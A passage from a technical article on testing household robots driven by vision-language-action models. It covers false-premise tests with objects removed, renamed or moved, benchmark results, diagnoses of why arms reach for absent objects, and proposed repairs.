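For each scenario $i$, $\lambda_i$ is how often its triggering condition occurs, $p_i$ is the probability that the robot then behaves hazardously, and $q_i$ is the probability that this injures someone. Suppose one of the robot's 20 daily false-premise commands asks it to pour boiling water into a missing mug. If the robot always pours, and a hand is in the way one time in 50, it scalds someone about seven times a year. An existence check that prevents nine pours in ten reduces this to about 0.7 times a year. Allowing the robot to handle only cold water prevents the scalding entirely.

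### One wrong image or many

Perception tests often measure the share of images that a system gets wrong, which doesn't show how the errors are spread over time. Suppose a robot processes two images a second and a reach takes four seconds, so each reach uses eight images. Two versions of this robot each misread the scene in 1% of all images.

In one version, the errors occur independently, so the chance that at least one of the eight images is wrong is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7%, and the chance that all eight are wrong is one in $10^{16}$. In the other version, the errors persist through a reach. Every image is wrong in 1% of reaches and none are wrong in the rest, so both chances are 1%.

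Whether persistent or independent errors are more dangerous depends on the action. Persistent errors are worse when the arm is reaching for something, because after a single wrong image it can correct its path at the next one. But if one wrong image is enough to make the arm tilt a kettle, independent errors are worse. The hazard list therefore needs an entry for each error pattern, stating how long it lasts and when in the task it occurs.

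Brief and persistent errors also need different remedies. Requiring several images to agree before the arm acts filters out brief errors but adds a delay. It doesn't help with a glass mug that the camera misses in every image, which the robot needs another viewpoint or another kind of sensor to detect. Many absent-object actions are probably persistent. If a VLA reaches for the place where the butter stood in training, the next image shows the same kitchen, so the model is likely to keep reaching for that place.

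### A list with no natural end

A car's function can be broad and still easy to state. For example, hands-off driving might be limited to divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. A VLA, by contrast, takes instructions in ordinary language. With 30 actions, 100 objects and 100 places, there are 300,000 possible instructions, and the kitchen robot would need 300 days at 1,000 commands a day to receive each one once. This count leaves out changes in where the furniture is, how the room is lit and whether the mug is hidden. *ARGOS* (2026), which derives safety requirements automatically from instructions, describes household robots as having an "effectively infinite operational design domain".

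This comparison slightly overstates how restricted cars are, since ISO 21448 also applies to level 5, full driving automation, whose operational design domain it lists as unlimited. But the task is still driving, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that the standard generally assumes losses will come mainly from crashes. A kitchen robot can hurt people by spilling, burning, dropping or forgetting things. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, add harms that depend on unspoken expectations. For example, someone who tells a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach and ammonia. The robot may make this mistake even when both bottles are where it looks for them and each movement is correct.

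The method is still worth using because there are far fewer hazards than scenarios. A single entry for hot liquid leaving a container with no confirmed vessel below covers tea, soup and frying oil. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, similarly links each cause of harm to a robot action and to the object properties that make it dangerous. *ARGOS* also uses object properties, and it found rare risks better than the methods it was compared with. Even an incomplete list is useful, because every entry gives the maker something to test or prohibit.

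The argument against this approach is that the sum $R$ contains only the scenarios somebody has listed. It leaves out the risk from the unknown hazardous area, which nobody can calculate from the list. Long trials can help to estimate that risk if future use resembles the trials, but another family has different cupboards and asks for different things. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) groups the changes a robot must handle into five kinds, including changes in the home, in the commands and in the robot's own components. It acknowledges that handling them would not guarantee safety in every possible home.

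The causes are also harder to find. Molloy and McDermid's method is to look for errors in a model of the surroundings, which the decision-making software has to treat as true. A VLA may have no such model to inspect. Its triggering condition could be a combination of lighting, clutter and wording that no one can describe, let alone vary one element at a time.

A robot also does not necessarily avoid a hazard that its model can recognise. In an example from *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, GPT-6 Astra recognised the risk of closing a door on a cat, but when it controlled the robot, it closed the door and hit the cat. Including the hazard table in a model's instructions would therefore be weak protection.

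These objections undermine any claim that the list is complete, but they matter much less when the list is used to decide what the robot may not do. A maker who bars the kitchen robot from hot liquids and the hob removes the scalds and the gas fire from the hazard table without testing every recipe, although the robot then can't make tea. The restriction also has to work when the VLA is wrong. If it depends on the same model recognising a hot kettle, the robot will pick up the kettle when the model mistakes it for a cold jug.

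## Testing a robot with objects removed, renamed or moved

A maker can estimate $p_i$, the probability that the robot behaves hazardously once a triggering condition occurs, by creating the condition on purpose. In the missing-mug example, the tester hides the mug, asks the robot to fetch it and records what the arm does.

The tester starts with tasks the robot can already do. They run each task normally, with every object in place and an instruction that matches the scene. Then they reset the robot and objects to the same starting state, make one premise of the instruction false and run the task again. The normal run matters because an arm that often misses a mug in full view will also fail when the mug is gone, and that failure wouldn't show that the robot had detected the mug was missing.

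The starting state includes the random numbers from which a flow-matching model builds each motion, because different numbers can produce different motions in identical scenes. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same random seeds and object positions in its simulated tests, so only the instruction differs between two runs. Nobody can restore a real kitchen that exactly, so a tester with a physical robot has to repeat each pair of runs several times.

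### Removing and renaming

A tester can make an instruction false by changing either the scene or the words. These tests are easy to confuse but reveal different errors. The table also includes two tests in which the task is still possible.

| Test | What the tester does | Correct response | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Takes the butter away and asks for butter | Abstain | The gripper closes on air |
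| Replacement | Puts a sponge where the butter was and asks for butter | Abstain | The arm picks up the sponge |
| Renaming to an absent object | Leaves the scene alone and asks for marmalade, which isn't there | Abstain | The arm picks up the butter |
| Renaming to a visible object | Leaves the scene alone and asks for the jam beside the butter | Pick up the jam | The arm picks up the butter |
| Displacement | Moves the butter and asks for butter | Pick up the butter in its new place | The arm reaches for the old place |

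A removal test gives the robot a familiar instruction when the object is missing. A renaming test leaves the camera image the same as in the normal run, so the arm can still take a familiar object.

VLAs can score higher on a new instruction when the object from the scene's training task is removed. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave three VLAs instructions that named a different visible object. The gripper touched the named object in 39.0% of rollouts on average. When the researchers removed the training object and kept the same instructions, this rose to 64.4%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 20% to 40%. A tester who changes the target named in the instruction and also removes the old target will therefore get a more flattering result than one who only changes the instruction.

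A robot that can follow a new instruction may still fail to abstain when the named object is missing. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 in 100 simulated scenes, with several instructions in each. When the instruction named a different visible object, the arm reached it in 72% of attempts and lifted it in 53%, compared with 74% and 48% for the original target. When the named object was not in the scene, the arm still reached some object in 99% of attempts and lifted one in 66%.

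Other policies don't switch to the newly named object. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) describes a test in which OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, never lifted that object and lifted the original one in 94.0% of episodes. The test also repeated the same scenes with an empty instruction, and in 96.0% of the pairs the arm lifted the same object first under both instructions. This comparison is an easy way to check whether the instruction affects the choice of object at all.

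Most of the 20 false-premise commands the kitchen robot gets each day resemble the removal test, because they name things that are normally in the kitchen. The renaming test is closer to a guest asking for something the family has never owned, or a planner inventing an object. A robot maker needs both tests and shouldn't use the rate from one to estimate the rate for the other.

Each test also needs a control for unfamiliarity. If the arm stays still after the tester removes the butter, the policy may have detected that the butter is missing, or the changed image may have disrupted it. To check, the tester can return the butter, remove the salt and ask for butter again. If the arm stays still again, it is reacting to the changed scene. For renaming, the matching control is an unusual instruction that correctly describes an object that is present, such as "get me the stuff for spreading on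 toast".

### Removal, replacement and displacement in LIBERO-PRO

In the best-known removal result, the arm closed on air where the salad dressing had been, but Zhou and colleagues present this only as an illustrated example. They don't report how many rollouts they ran without the bottle or how many ended the same way. They also give no counts for their replacement example, in which the arm picked up alphabet soup. The two examples show that the errors occur, but a maker cannot estimate $p_i$ from them.

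Zhou and colleagues moved the target away from its usual position and measured how often three models still completed the task. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the shift exceeded about 0.2 of the simulator's distance units. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at shifts of up to about 0.4 units, but not beyond that. A robot's maker can learn much more from moving an object in steps than from a single large shift, because the steps show how far the object can be from its usual place before the robot stops finding it.

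But a falling success rate doesn't show where the arm went. The arm might have reached the butter in its new place and failed to grasp it, or it might have reached for the old place, as Zhou and colleagues describe. To separate these errors, the tester should record where the gripper first closes, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Even then, it can remain unclear why the arm goes to the old destination. LIBERO-PRO's position test swaps the positions of the requested object and another one, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the arm would move the same way whether it was repeating the task it learned for this scene or going to the place it learned for this object. LIBERO-PRO's task test separates these explanations by leaving the scene alone and requesting a different object. An arm repeating the scene's task goes to the old target, while an arm that learned a place for each object goes to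 where the new target stood in training.

A high score on a test that changes objects' appearance can also mislead. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces official scores showing that OpenVLA succeeded in 93.0% of attempts when objects changed in colour, texture or size, but in none when they changed places. For π0.5, the figures were 96.0% and 20.8%. Zhou and colleagues regard much of the apparent robustness to new appearances as an illusion. A policy that goes to a memorised place doesn't need to see an object well, so recolouring the object makes little difference. A recolouring test therefore can't replace a test in which the object is removed or moved.

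### Renaming in 2,826 tasks

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, provide rates for false instructions across many tasks. They leave LIBERO's scenes as they are and rewrite the instructions, so their benchmark uses the renaming design. It contains four kinds of false premise:

- In an object-grounding conflict, the instruction names an object, destination or container that the scene doesn't contain.
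- In a spatial-relation conflict, the objects are there but not in the stated arrangement, such as a bowl supposedly to the left of a plate that is on its right.
- In an instruction-internal conflict, the instruction contradicts itself.
- In a physical-feasibility conflict, the objects are there but the requested action is impossible.

Each task has one or more steps and one or more conflicting elements. Hou and colleagues inspected every case by hand and discarded those in which the supposedly missing object was in the scene, which left 1,413 cases. They used each case with and without an added request to check the premises first, making 2,826 tasks.

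The study ran each of eight VLAs through 14,130 rollouts with false premises, using five starting states per task. It paired each rollout with a normal one, in which the same model attempted the original task from the same starting state. It then checked whether the robot in the false-premise rollout had still completed the original task, which it was no longer told to do.

In object-grounding conflicts without the added request, the robots often still completed the original task, doing so in 64.3% of rollouts on average, compared with 89.8% in the matching normal rollouts. For example, a robot whose instruction named a violin instead of the salad dressing might still put the salad dressing in the basket. The average also includes cases in which only the destination was missing, so in some rollouts the robot picked up the right object but put it somewhere the instruction hadn't named.

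Across all four kinds of conflict, false premises reduced the completion rate for the original task by 17.3 percentage points for π0.5, the least affected model, and by 56.2 for OpenVLA, the most affected.

The added request to check the premises had mixed effects and made some models worse at ordinary tasks. With it, OpenVLA completed the original task 5.4 percentage points less often when the premises were false, but also 20.2 points less often when they were true. For π0-FAST, a version of π0 that predicts its motion as tokens, the drops were 20.8 and 38.8 points. If OpenVLA's figures applied to the kitchen robot, the request would prevent about one unwanted completion among the 20 false-premise commands each day and cause about 200 more of the 980 sound commands to fail.

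### When a failed task is not a refusal

If the robot doesn't complete the original task, it may have abstained, or it may have reached for the salad dressing and dropped it. Hou and colleagues call the second pattern *failed persistence*, in which the arm keeps pursuing the task but fails. To detect it, they use three measures to compare the motion in each pair of rollouts.

The first is the *target approach ratio* (TAR). Let $d_0$ be the gripper's starting distance from the nearest object that the original task involves moving, and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance it reaches. The approach is $A = \max(d_0 - d_{\min},\, 0)$, and the ratio is

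$$\text{TAR} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{A^-}{A^+}\right)$$

where $-$ marks the rollout with the false premise and $+$ the normal one. A value of 0 means that the arm never came closer to the object, and 1 means that it came at least as much closer as in the normal rollout.

*Trajectory similarity* (TS) compares the paths:

$$\text{TS} = \exp\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma L}\right), \qquad \sigma = 0.10 \text{ m}$$

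An algorithm called dynamic time warping first matches the points of the two paths, so that a slower movement along the same route still counts as similar. $D$ is the sum of the distances between matched points and $L$ is the number of matches, so $D/L$ is the average gap. A gap of 1 cm gives a similarity of 0.90, and a gap of 10 cm gives 0.37. Hou and colleagues also calculate the similarity for the first 20 actions alone.

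*Action magnitude suppression* (AMS) measures how much weaker the motion commands became:

$$\text{AMS} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{I^-}{I^+}\right), \qquad I = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{6}\left(\frac{a_{t,j}}{\gamma_j}\right)^2}$$

Here $H$ is the number of actions, $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th of the six movement commands at step $t$, and $\gamma_j$ is the typical size of that command in the normal rollout. Gripper commands don't count toward the score. A robot that sends only zero movement commands scores 1, and one whose movement commands are as large as usual scores 0.

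An invented pair of rollouts shows how the measures work together. In the normal rollout, the instruction is "put the butter on the tray". The gripper starts 40 cm from the butter, comes within 2 cm and completes the task. In the second rollout, the tester asks for marmalade, but there is none. The gripper heads for the butter, comes within 5 cm, closes too early and moves to the tray empty. It gets 35 cm closer to the butter instead of 38 cm, so TAR is 35/38, or 0.92. If the two paths are 3 cm apart on average, TS is 0.74. If the commands are 90% as strong as in the normal rollout, AMS is 0.10.

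As with the missing salad dressing, this rollout has the same outcome as one in which the robot stayed still, but a still robot would have a TAR of 0 and an AMS of 1. A failed task therefore shouldn't count as a refusal.

The results for object-grounding conflicts, again without the added request, suggest that the arms usually went for the original object:

| Model | Normal task completed | Original task completed under a false premise | TAR | AMS |
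|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.8% | 32.0% | 0.881 | 0.275 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 79.0% | 0.945 | 0.048 |
| π0 | 92.0% | 66.0% | 0.939 | 0.074 |
| π0-FAST | 77.3% | 45.2% | 0.907 | 0.106 |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 76.8% | 0.916 | 0.066 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93.8% | 78.5% | 0.940 | 0.082 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.2% | 76.4% | 0.947 | 0.102 |
| UniVLA | 79.8% | 60.2% | 0.919 | 0.095 |

The average TAR is 0.923. OpenVLA's TAR is 0.881, so it approached the object nearly as far as the other models did, even though it completed the original task in only 32.0% of rollouts. Judged by that completion rate alone, it would look much more cautious than the others.

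These averages include the rollouts in which the robot succeeded, so Hou and colleagues also looked at failures separately. They kept the pairs in which the normal rollout succeeded and the false-premise rollout failed. Over all four kinds of conflict, the average TAR in these failures ranged from 0.586 to 0.741 across models, and the average AMS from 0.133 to 0.370. For every model, at least a quarter of the failures had a TAR of about 0.9 or more. But the values varied widely, and some of these failures may have been genuine stops. Hou and colleagues use the term for a recurring pattern and don't sort individual rollouts into persistence and refusal.

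Their measure of early similarity is weaker evidence. Its average in the failures was between 0.653 and 0.845, but even an arm that doesn't move can score about 0.6. This happens if the normal arm moves 10 cm in a straight line during its first 20 actions, because the motionless arm hasn't had time to fall far behind. TAR doesn't have this problem, although it can count an arm that was heading for something next to the butter. AMS has a different weakness. Because it averages over the whole rollout, an arm that reaches for the butter, misses and then stays still until time runs out can score fairly high.

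A maker who has to pass or fail individual rollouts needs simpler categories. Jang and colleagues sort rollouts by whether the robot completes any task in the scene, touches something without completing a task, moves at least 5 cm without contact, or does not start. Only the last counts as holding still. In a removal test, the tester can also record which of Lee and colleagues' three stages of state hallucination the robot reached, because a robot that stops after closing its gripper on air has made a smaller error than one that completes the whole delivery with an empty gripper.

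### Mistakes that distort the result

A robot that never moves passes every test in which the requested object is absent. Yang and colleagues added a check that blocks motion if the instruction doesn't match the scene, and the first version blocked all 20 attempts at tasks that the robot could have done. In its training data, all the false instructions came from one group of scenes and all the true ones from another, so the check had learned to recognise the scenes. Testing it only with false instructions would not have revealed this failure. A test therefore needs true and false instructions in the same scenes.

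After retraining, the check let all 20 feasible attempts through. With so few attempts, the false refusal rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. For the kitchen robot, that would mean more than 130 false refusals a day.

The tester also has to confirm that the object named in the instruction is absent. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced object names in LIBERO instructions with random nouns such as "volcano" and "umbrella". In the Object suite, π0.5 still completed the original task in 96.6% of attempts, compared with 98.2% with the original wording. The 96.6% is higher than the 76.8% in the table above, but it mixes instructions that named absent targets with instructions that still named the right one. The program replaced only words from a list of 45, which includes "basket" but omits "ketchup", so an instruction to put the ketchup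 in the basket would still name the ketchup. The list of replacement nouns also contains "milk", which is present in some of the scenes.

Automatic measures of motion can also be hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues tested 30 mismatched pairs of scene and instruction three times each and measured how much the video changed from frame to frame. They didn't run this measurement on their original policy, but they saw in the videos that it kept manipulating objects in essentially every mismatched rollout. After they trained it with examples in which the right response was to stay still, about 41% of frames still showed movement. They interpret this as interference in roughly four in ten rollouts, but the arm could instead have moved for 41% of the time in every rollout. The measure also can't distinguish an arm reaching for a glass from one withdrawing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that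 they still need a measure that counts distinct behaviours.

Unequal rollout lengths also distort the results. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a rollout with a valid target could end as soon as the robot lifted it, while a rollout without one always ran for the full time. The arm had longer to pick something up in the second case, so the 66% for absent objects and the 48% for the original target aren't directly comparable. The 66% still shows that the policy often lifted something when it had no valid target.

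### Real robots and the newest models

Nearly all of these results come from simulation, where a tester can delete a bottle and restore everything else exactly. Simulated scenes usually lack the glare, steam and half-hidden objects that the hazard table lists as triggering conditions. Zhao and colleagues found that training on their simulated data improved a real robot's performance, but they say they haven't shown that scores or rankings in their simulator predict those on real robots.

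The best real-robot evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who ran renaming tests in six physical scenes. Each new instruction named another object that the robot could see and reach. π0.5 picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. In the corresponding simulated test, the two policies completed the original task in 69.5% and 90.9% of trials, so simulation predicted this error well, at least for these policies and scenes.

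These trials don't test abstention, because the robot could have carried out every instruction. No published study seems to give a comparable count of how often a physical arm closes its gripper on air after someone removes the object. Such a test would need little equipment. The tester could mark where the mug and the robot stand, alternate runs with and without the mug, and film the gripper. Because the test is meant to provoke a wrong motion, the tester should use cold water and a low speed and keep everyone out of the arm's reach.

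Another gap is that the absence tests described here cover only some of the newest models. They include GR00T N1.7 and Leap-VLA, both from 2026, but not π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2.5. General-purpose models have also begun to control robots directly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given examples in its prompt, succeeded in 111 of 126 attempts on a benchmark of humanoid robot tasks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes tests of the same model's depth perception, learning from examples and understanding of touch.

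GPT-6 Astra might do better than the VLAs in the table because it can abstain by replying in text. Success on valid tasks is not evidence that it would. For example, π0.5 completed 96.5% of the normal tasks in the object-grounding pairs, but it also completed the original task in 76.8% of the rollouts where the instruction no longer called for it.

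## Finding the cause of a false action

Suppose the kitchen robot reaches for missing butter in eight of ten removal tests. Its maker now has an estimate of $p_i$ but doesn't know what to repair. The planner may have included butter that wasn't there, or the policy may have repeated a motion from training. The part of the image that shows the object may have too little influence on the motion. The gripper may have closed early and the policy continued anyway. Or the design of the action output may make some bad motions unavoidable, however good the training is.

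The wrong repair can make a robot worse. Zhang and colleagues applied a method to π0.5 that strengthens the influence of the whole instruction. They then asked for a can of alphabet soup that they had moved from its training position, where butter now stood. The gripper closed on the soup first in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21 without the method, and mostly closed on the butter instead. The instruction was already directing the arm to the soup's old position, and the method increased that effect.

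### When the planner invents the target

A planner's errors are the easiest to find because it writes its steps in words. If the owner asks for toast and the planner's output includes "pick up the butter" when there is no butter, the maker can find the mistake in the log. To confirm the cause of the false motion, the maker can restore the scene and give the policy a correct step written by hand. If the false motion disappears, the planner caused it.

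*HEAL* measures how often planners make this mistake. It gave 12 language models 2,574 prompts based on two simulated household environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contained a task and a written list of the objects in the scene, and the model had to turn the task into formal goals, such as "the soap is inside the washing machine". The list was accurate, so poor vision could not have caused any errors.

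The researchers created four kinds of mismatch by mentioning an absent object in the task, removing a needed object from the scene, replacing object names with synonyms, or swapping in the objects from an unrelated scene so that everything the task needed was missing. The table shows the share of missing objects that still appeared in the models' goals in VirtualHome.

| Model | A needed object missing | All needed objects missing |
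|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 47.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 20.1% |

Rates were much lower in BEHAVIOR, where the task descriptions are closer to the goals the model has to write. GPT-4o's rate there was 9.9% when all needed objects were missing. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In VirtualHome, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 47.1% with step-by-step reasoning off and 61.9% with it on. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so a current planner may do better.

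The other two mismatches are weaker evidence of dangerous plans. In one example, the researchers added a warning not to bump into a printer, although the scene had no printer, and the model wrote a goal of not touching the printer. That counts as a hallucination, but a robot following that goal would do nothing wrong. Calling a pail a bucket also counts as a hallucination.

Some bad plans name only objects that are in the room. One model was told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, and it turned on the shower. Another reported that there was no cat to pick up, then planned to pick up some clothes instead. A check that only compares the names in a plan with the objects in the room would pass both plans.

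*HEAL* also tested two ways of prompting the model to revise its answer. When all the needed objects were missing, general advice reduced Llama 3 8B's rate from 66.5% to 59.1%. Telling the model which objects it had invented reduced the rate to 25.4%, but this works only if another part of the system has already detected what is absent. The experiments end with written goals, so they show what a planner might pass to a policy but not how the policy would act on it.

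### When the policy replays its training

If the instruction is correct and the arm still goes to the wrong place, the policy may be repeating a learned motion. A removal test can't show what triggers the repetition, because both the scene and the instruction are familiar.

Fang and colleagues found strong evidence that the scene can trigger the action. They ran three VLAs on ordinary LIBERO tasks without any instruction. OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1% of them, π0.5 51.7% and π0 18.5%. With the instruction, each model completed at least 94%. The exception was a suite in which all ten tasks use the same scene, so the image doesn't identify the task. No model completed more than about 10% of that suite without an instruction.

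The LIBERO-CF benchmark keeps the familiar scenes but gives instructions for other tasks that are possible in them. π0.5 touched the newly requested object in 30.8% of rollouts and the object from the scene's original task in 65.6%. It completed the original task in 60.9%.

LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests together distinguish the scene's influence from the instruction's. The task test keeps the scene the same but changes the instruction to name another object. If the scene determines the motion, the arm goes to the original target's place. If the policy uses the instruction to recall a place, the arm goes to where the requested object was in training. If the policy locates the requested object in the image, the arm goes to the object itself.

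Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on six VLAs. In the position test, π0.5 reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes, and the other five models never did. The task test revealed two causes. The table shows where the gripper first closed, leaving out the few attempts that ended elsewhere.

| Model | Attempts | Place of the scene's original target | Requested object's training place | Requested object |
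|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a *scene shortcut* and the second an *instruction shortcut*. Their result for π0.5 seems to conflict with LIBERO-CF, where the scene usually determined the action. One likely reason is that many LIBERO-CF instructions name objects that appeared only as background in training, such as a cookie box. The policy then has no remembered location for the object and may rely on the scene instead. Zhang and colleagues also chose only scenes in which the two shortcuts lead to different places.

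Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found similar behaviour in a wider set of changed tasks. Of 381 rollouts with π0.5, 69% followed a familiar behaviour from training, and only 4% broke down into incoherent motion. In nine rollouts, the researchers swapped the objects and also shifted them by 10 centimetres. Each time, the arm followed the shifted object in the familiar slot, although it was the wrong one. The arm was therefore using vision to adjust its path rather than replaying fixed coordinates, but vision did not correct its choice of target.

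### Whether the policy has found the object

A policy that reaches for an object's old location may have failed to find the object in the image, or it may have found it and still reached for the wrong place. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues examined the models' internal computations. These models are transformers, networks in which each token receives information from other tokens according to computed weights, called *attention*.

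After an object moved, the attention from its name to its new position was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 and 0.8 times the average in π0. So π0.5 usually connects the name with the right part of the image and π0 does not, although both models mostly move the arm to the old position.

Attention alone doesn't show that the policy uses the information, so Zhang and colleagues blocked two pathways by which the instruction can influence the motion. In the grounding pathway, information about the instruction enters the image tokens, which then affect the action. In the direct pathway, the information goes straight from the instruction to the action tokens. Blocking either one leaves the image and the instruction unchanged.

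With neither pathway cut, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. This stricter count excludes reaches in two tasks where the object had moved to another place familiar from training. Cutting the grounding pathway reduced the count to 0, and cutting the direct pathway raised it to 64. The policy was therefore using its visual input, but the direct pathway often overrode it. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway cut, so an ordinary success test would not reveal this conflict.

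The separation isn't perfect, because the instruction tokens on the direct pathway also contain information from the image, and the image tokens may also carry a remembered location. All of these tests used one simulated arm.

### Repairs for a replayed motion

Fang and colleagues' repair compares the motion a policy proposes with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_0 + \omega(a_\ell - a_0)$$

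Here $a_0$ is the motion without the instruction, $a_\ell$ is the motion with it, and $\omega$ is 1.5 for π0.5. On LIBERO-CF, the method raised the share of rollouts in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. The share rose to 46.3% when a separate network, trained without instructions, produced $a_0$. The method suits failures caused by a scene shortcut. When the cause is an instruction shortcut, it can make the failure worse, as it did with the soup, because it amplifies the instruction's whole effect on the motion, including the pull toward the remembered place.

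Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the two pathways separately. Their method changes the correction $v$ that the flow-matching network computes at each step:

$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

The terms $v_g$ and $v_d$ are the contributions of the grounding and direct pathways, estimated by blocking each pathway and measuring how $v$ changes. On LIBERO-PRO's Object tasks with swapped positions, the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

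This repair works only if the policy has found the object. It did not make the arm reach for the barbecue sauce more often, whose name did not single out the right bottle in the image. In another set of scenes, Zhang and colleagues moved objects more than 30 centimetres, and the repair increased the number of episodes in which the arm reached them from 0 to only 17 of 246.

Chen and colleagues instead changed the training by adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different motions in visibly different scenes, so a remembered motion no longer fits all the data. In tests on a real arm, a model trained this way moved objects from unfamiliar positions to the correct place in 35 of 40 attempts, compared with 3 of 40 for a model trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations.

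The scenes have to look different enough for the policy to tell them apart. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes from front to back, which changed the required motion but left the main objects in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone and had little in the image to help it choose which motion to make.

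These repairs help an arm find an object that is present. Nothing in them would keep the arm still when the object is missing, and the tests used to evaluate them don't measure whether it stays still.

### When the object has little influence on the motion

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, measured how much a policy's internal state depends on the target. They covered the object in the camera image with the image's average colour and compared the model's internal numbers before and after:

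$$\text{object awareness} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{masked}} - h_{\text{original}}\rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{original}}\rVert}$$

The vector $h$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. A score of 0 means that hiding the object did not change the hidden state at that layer. In π0.5, object awareness rose through the early and middle layers and then fell towards the end, where the model produces the motion. At layer 18 the score was 0.056, so hiding the object changed the hidden state by about 5.6% of its size.

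Any damage to an image might change the hidden state, so Zhao and colleagues also covered the same number of scattered pixels and a background rectangle of similar size as controls. Covering the object had 1.8 times the effect of the stronger control.

Their repair, also called STAR, carries information from earlier layers forward. Each layer normally adds an update $\Delta h_k$ to the hidden state. In the last third of the layers, STAR replaces that update with a running average:

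$$m_k = \beta m_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\Delta h_k$$

For π0.5, $\beta$ varies between 0.25 and 0.55 and is higher when the arm is moving steadily. Varying $\beta$ this way raised object awareness from 0.056 to 0.087 but hardly changed the attention maps, so a maker who looked only at attention would have missed the difference.

The gain is only partly specific to the object. With STAR, covering the object had 2.0 times the effect of the stronger control, up from 1.8. Together with the awareness scores, these ratios imply that the control score rose from about 0.031 to 0.044. Sensitivity to irrelevant parts of the image therefore increased by about 40%, compared with 55% for sensitivity to the object.

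The effect on behaviour was also modest. π0.5's average success on five kinds of LIBERO-PRO change rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Its success rose from 6.8% to 18.8% when the task changed, but fell from 9.2% to 7.2% when objects swapped places. A real arm put a pear in a bowl in 19 of 40 attempts, up from 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A low awareness score also doesn't prove that the missing evidence caused a false reach, because the size of a change in the hidden state doesn't determine how much the motion changes. A more direct test would compare the motions the model computes from the original and masked images, using the same random numbers for both. The maker could do this on recorded images with the motors off. If the path planned from the masked image still ends at the covered butter, the policy would probably reach for butter that someone had taken away.

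### When the policy carries on with an empty gripper

Lee and colleagues studied state hallucination in OpenVLA and π0.5. They used the simulator's record of the actual positions of the gripper and the object to sort rollouts into successes without hallucination, failures with it, and failures without it. Then they looked inside the models for differences between these groups.

They first mapped the attention from the action tokens to the image just before events such as a grasp. Attention was concentrated on the gripper and the target in successful rollouts, but was weaker there and more spread out over the background in hallucinated failures. These maps are representative examples, so they suggest a pattern but don't show how reliably it would predict a failure.

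For a closer look, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that re-expresses another network's internal numbers as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. Theirs had 4,096 features, with at most 100 active for each image token.

Lee and colleagues averaged each feature over a region of the image, such as the gripper, and recorded its peak during each rollout. They then calculated how strongly it was associated with hallucination:

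$$s = \bar m_{\text{HF}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar m_{\text{CS}} + \bar m_{\text{NF}})$$

The three terms are the feature's average peaks in hallucinated failures, clean successes and other failures. A high $s$ means the feature was more active in hallucinated failures. Some features were barely active in successful rollouts and became active around when the gripper closed on air.

### Unlearning the features

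Lee and colleagues' repair, SOUL, retrains the policy to weaken five of these feature-region pairs and strengthen five associated with success. It updates only a small set of added weights. Lee and colleagues tested OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with visual changes, and π0.5 on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens.

| Share of rollouts | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
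|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 22.9% |
| Gripper closed on air | 70.0% | 44.0% | 39.0% | 22.9% |
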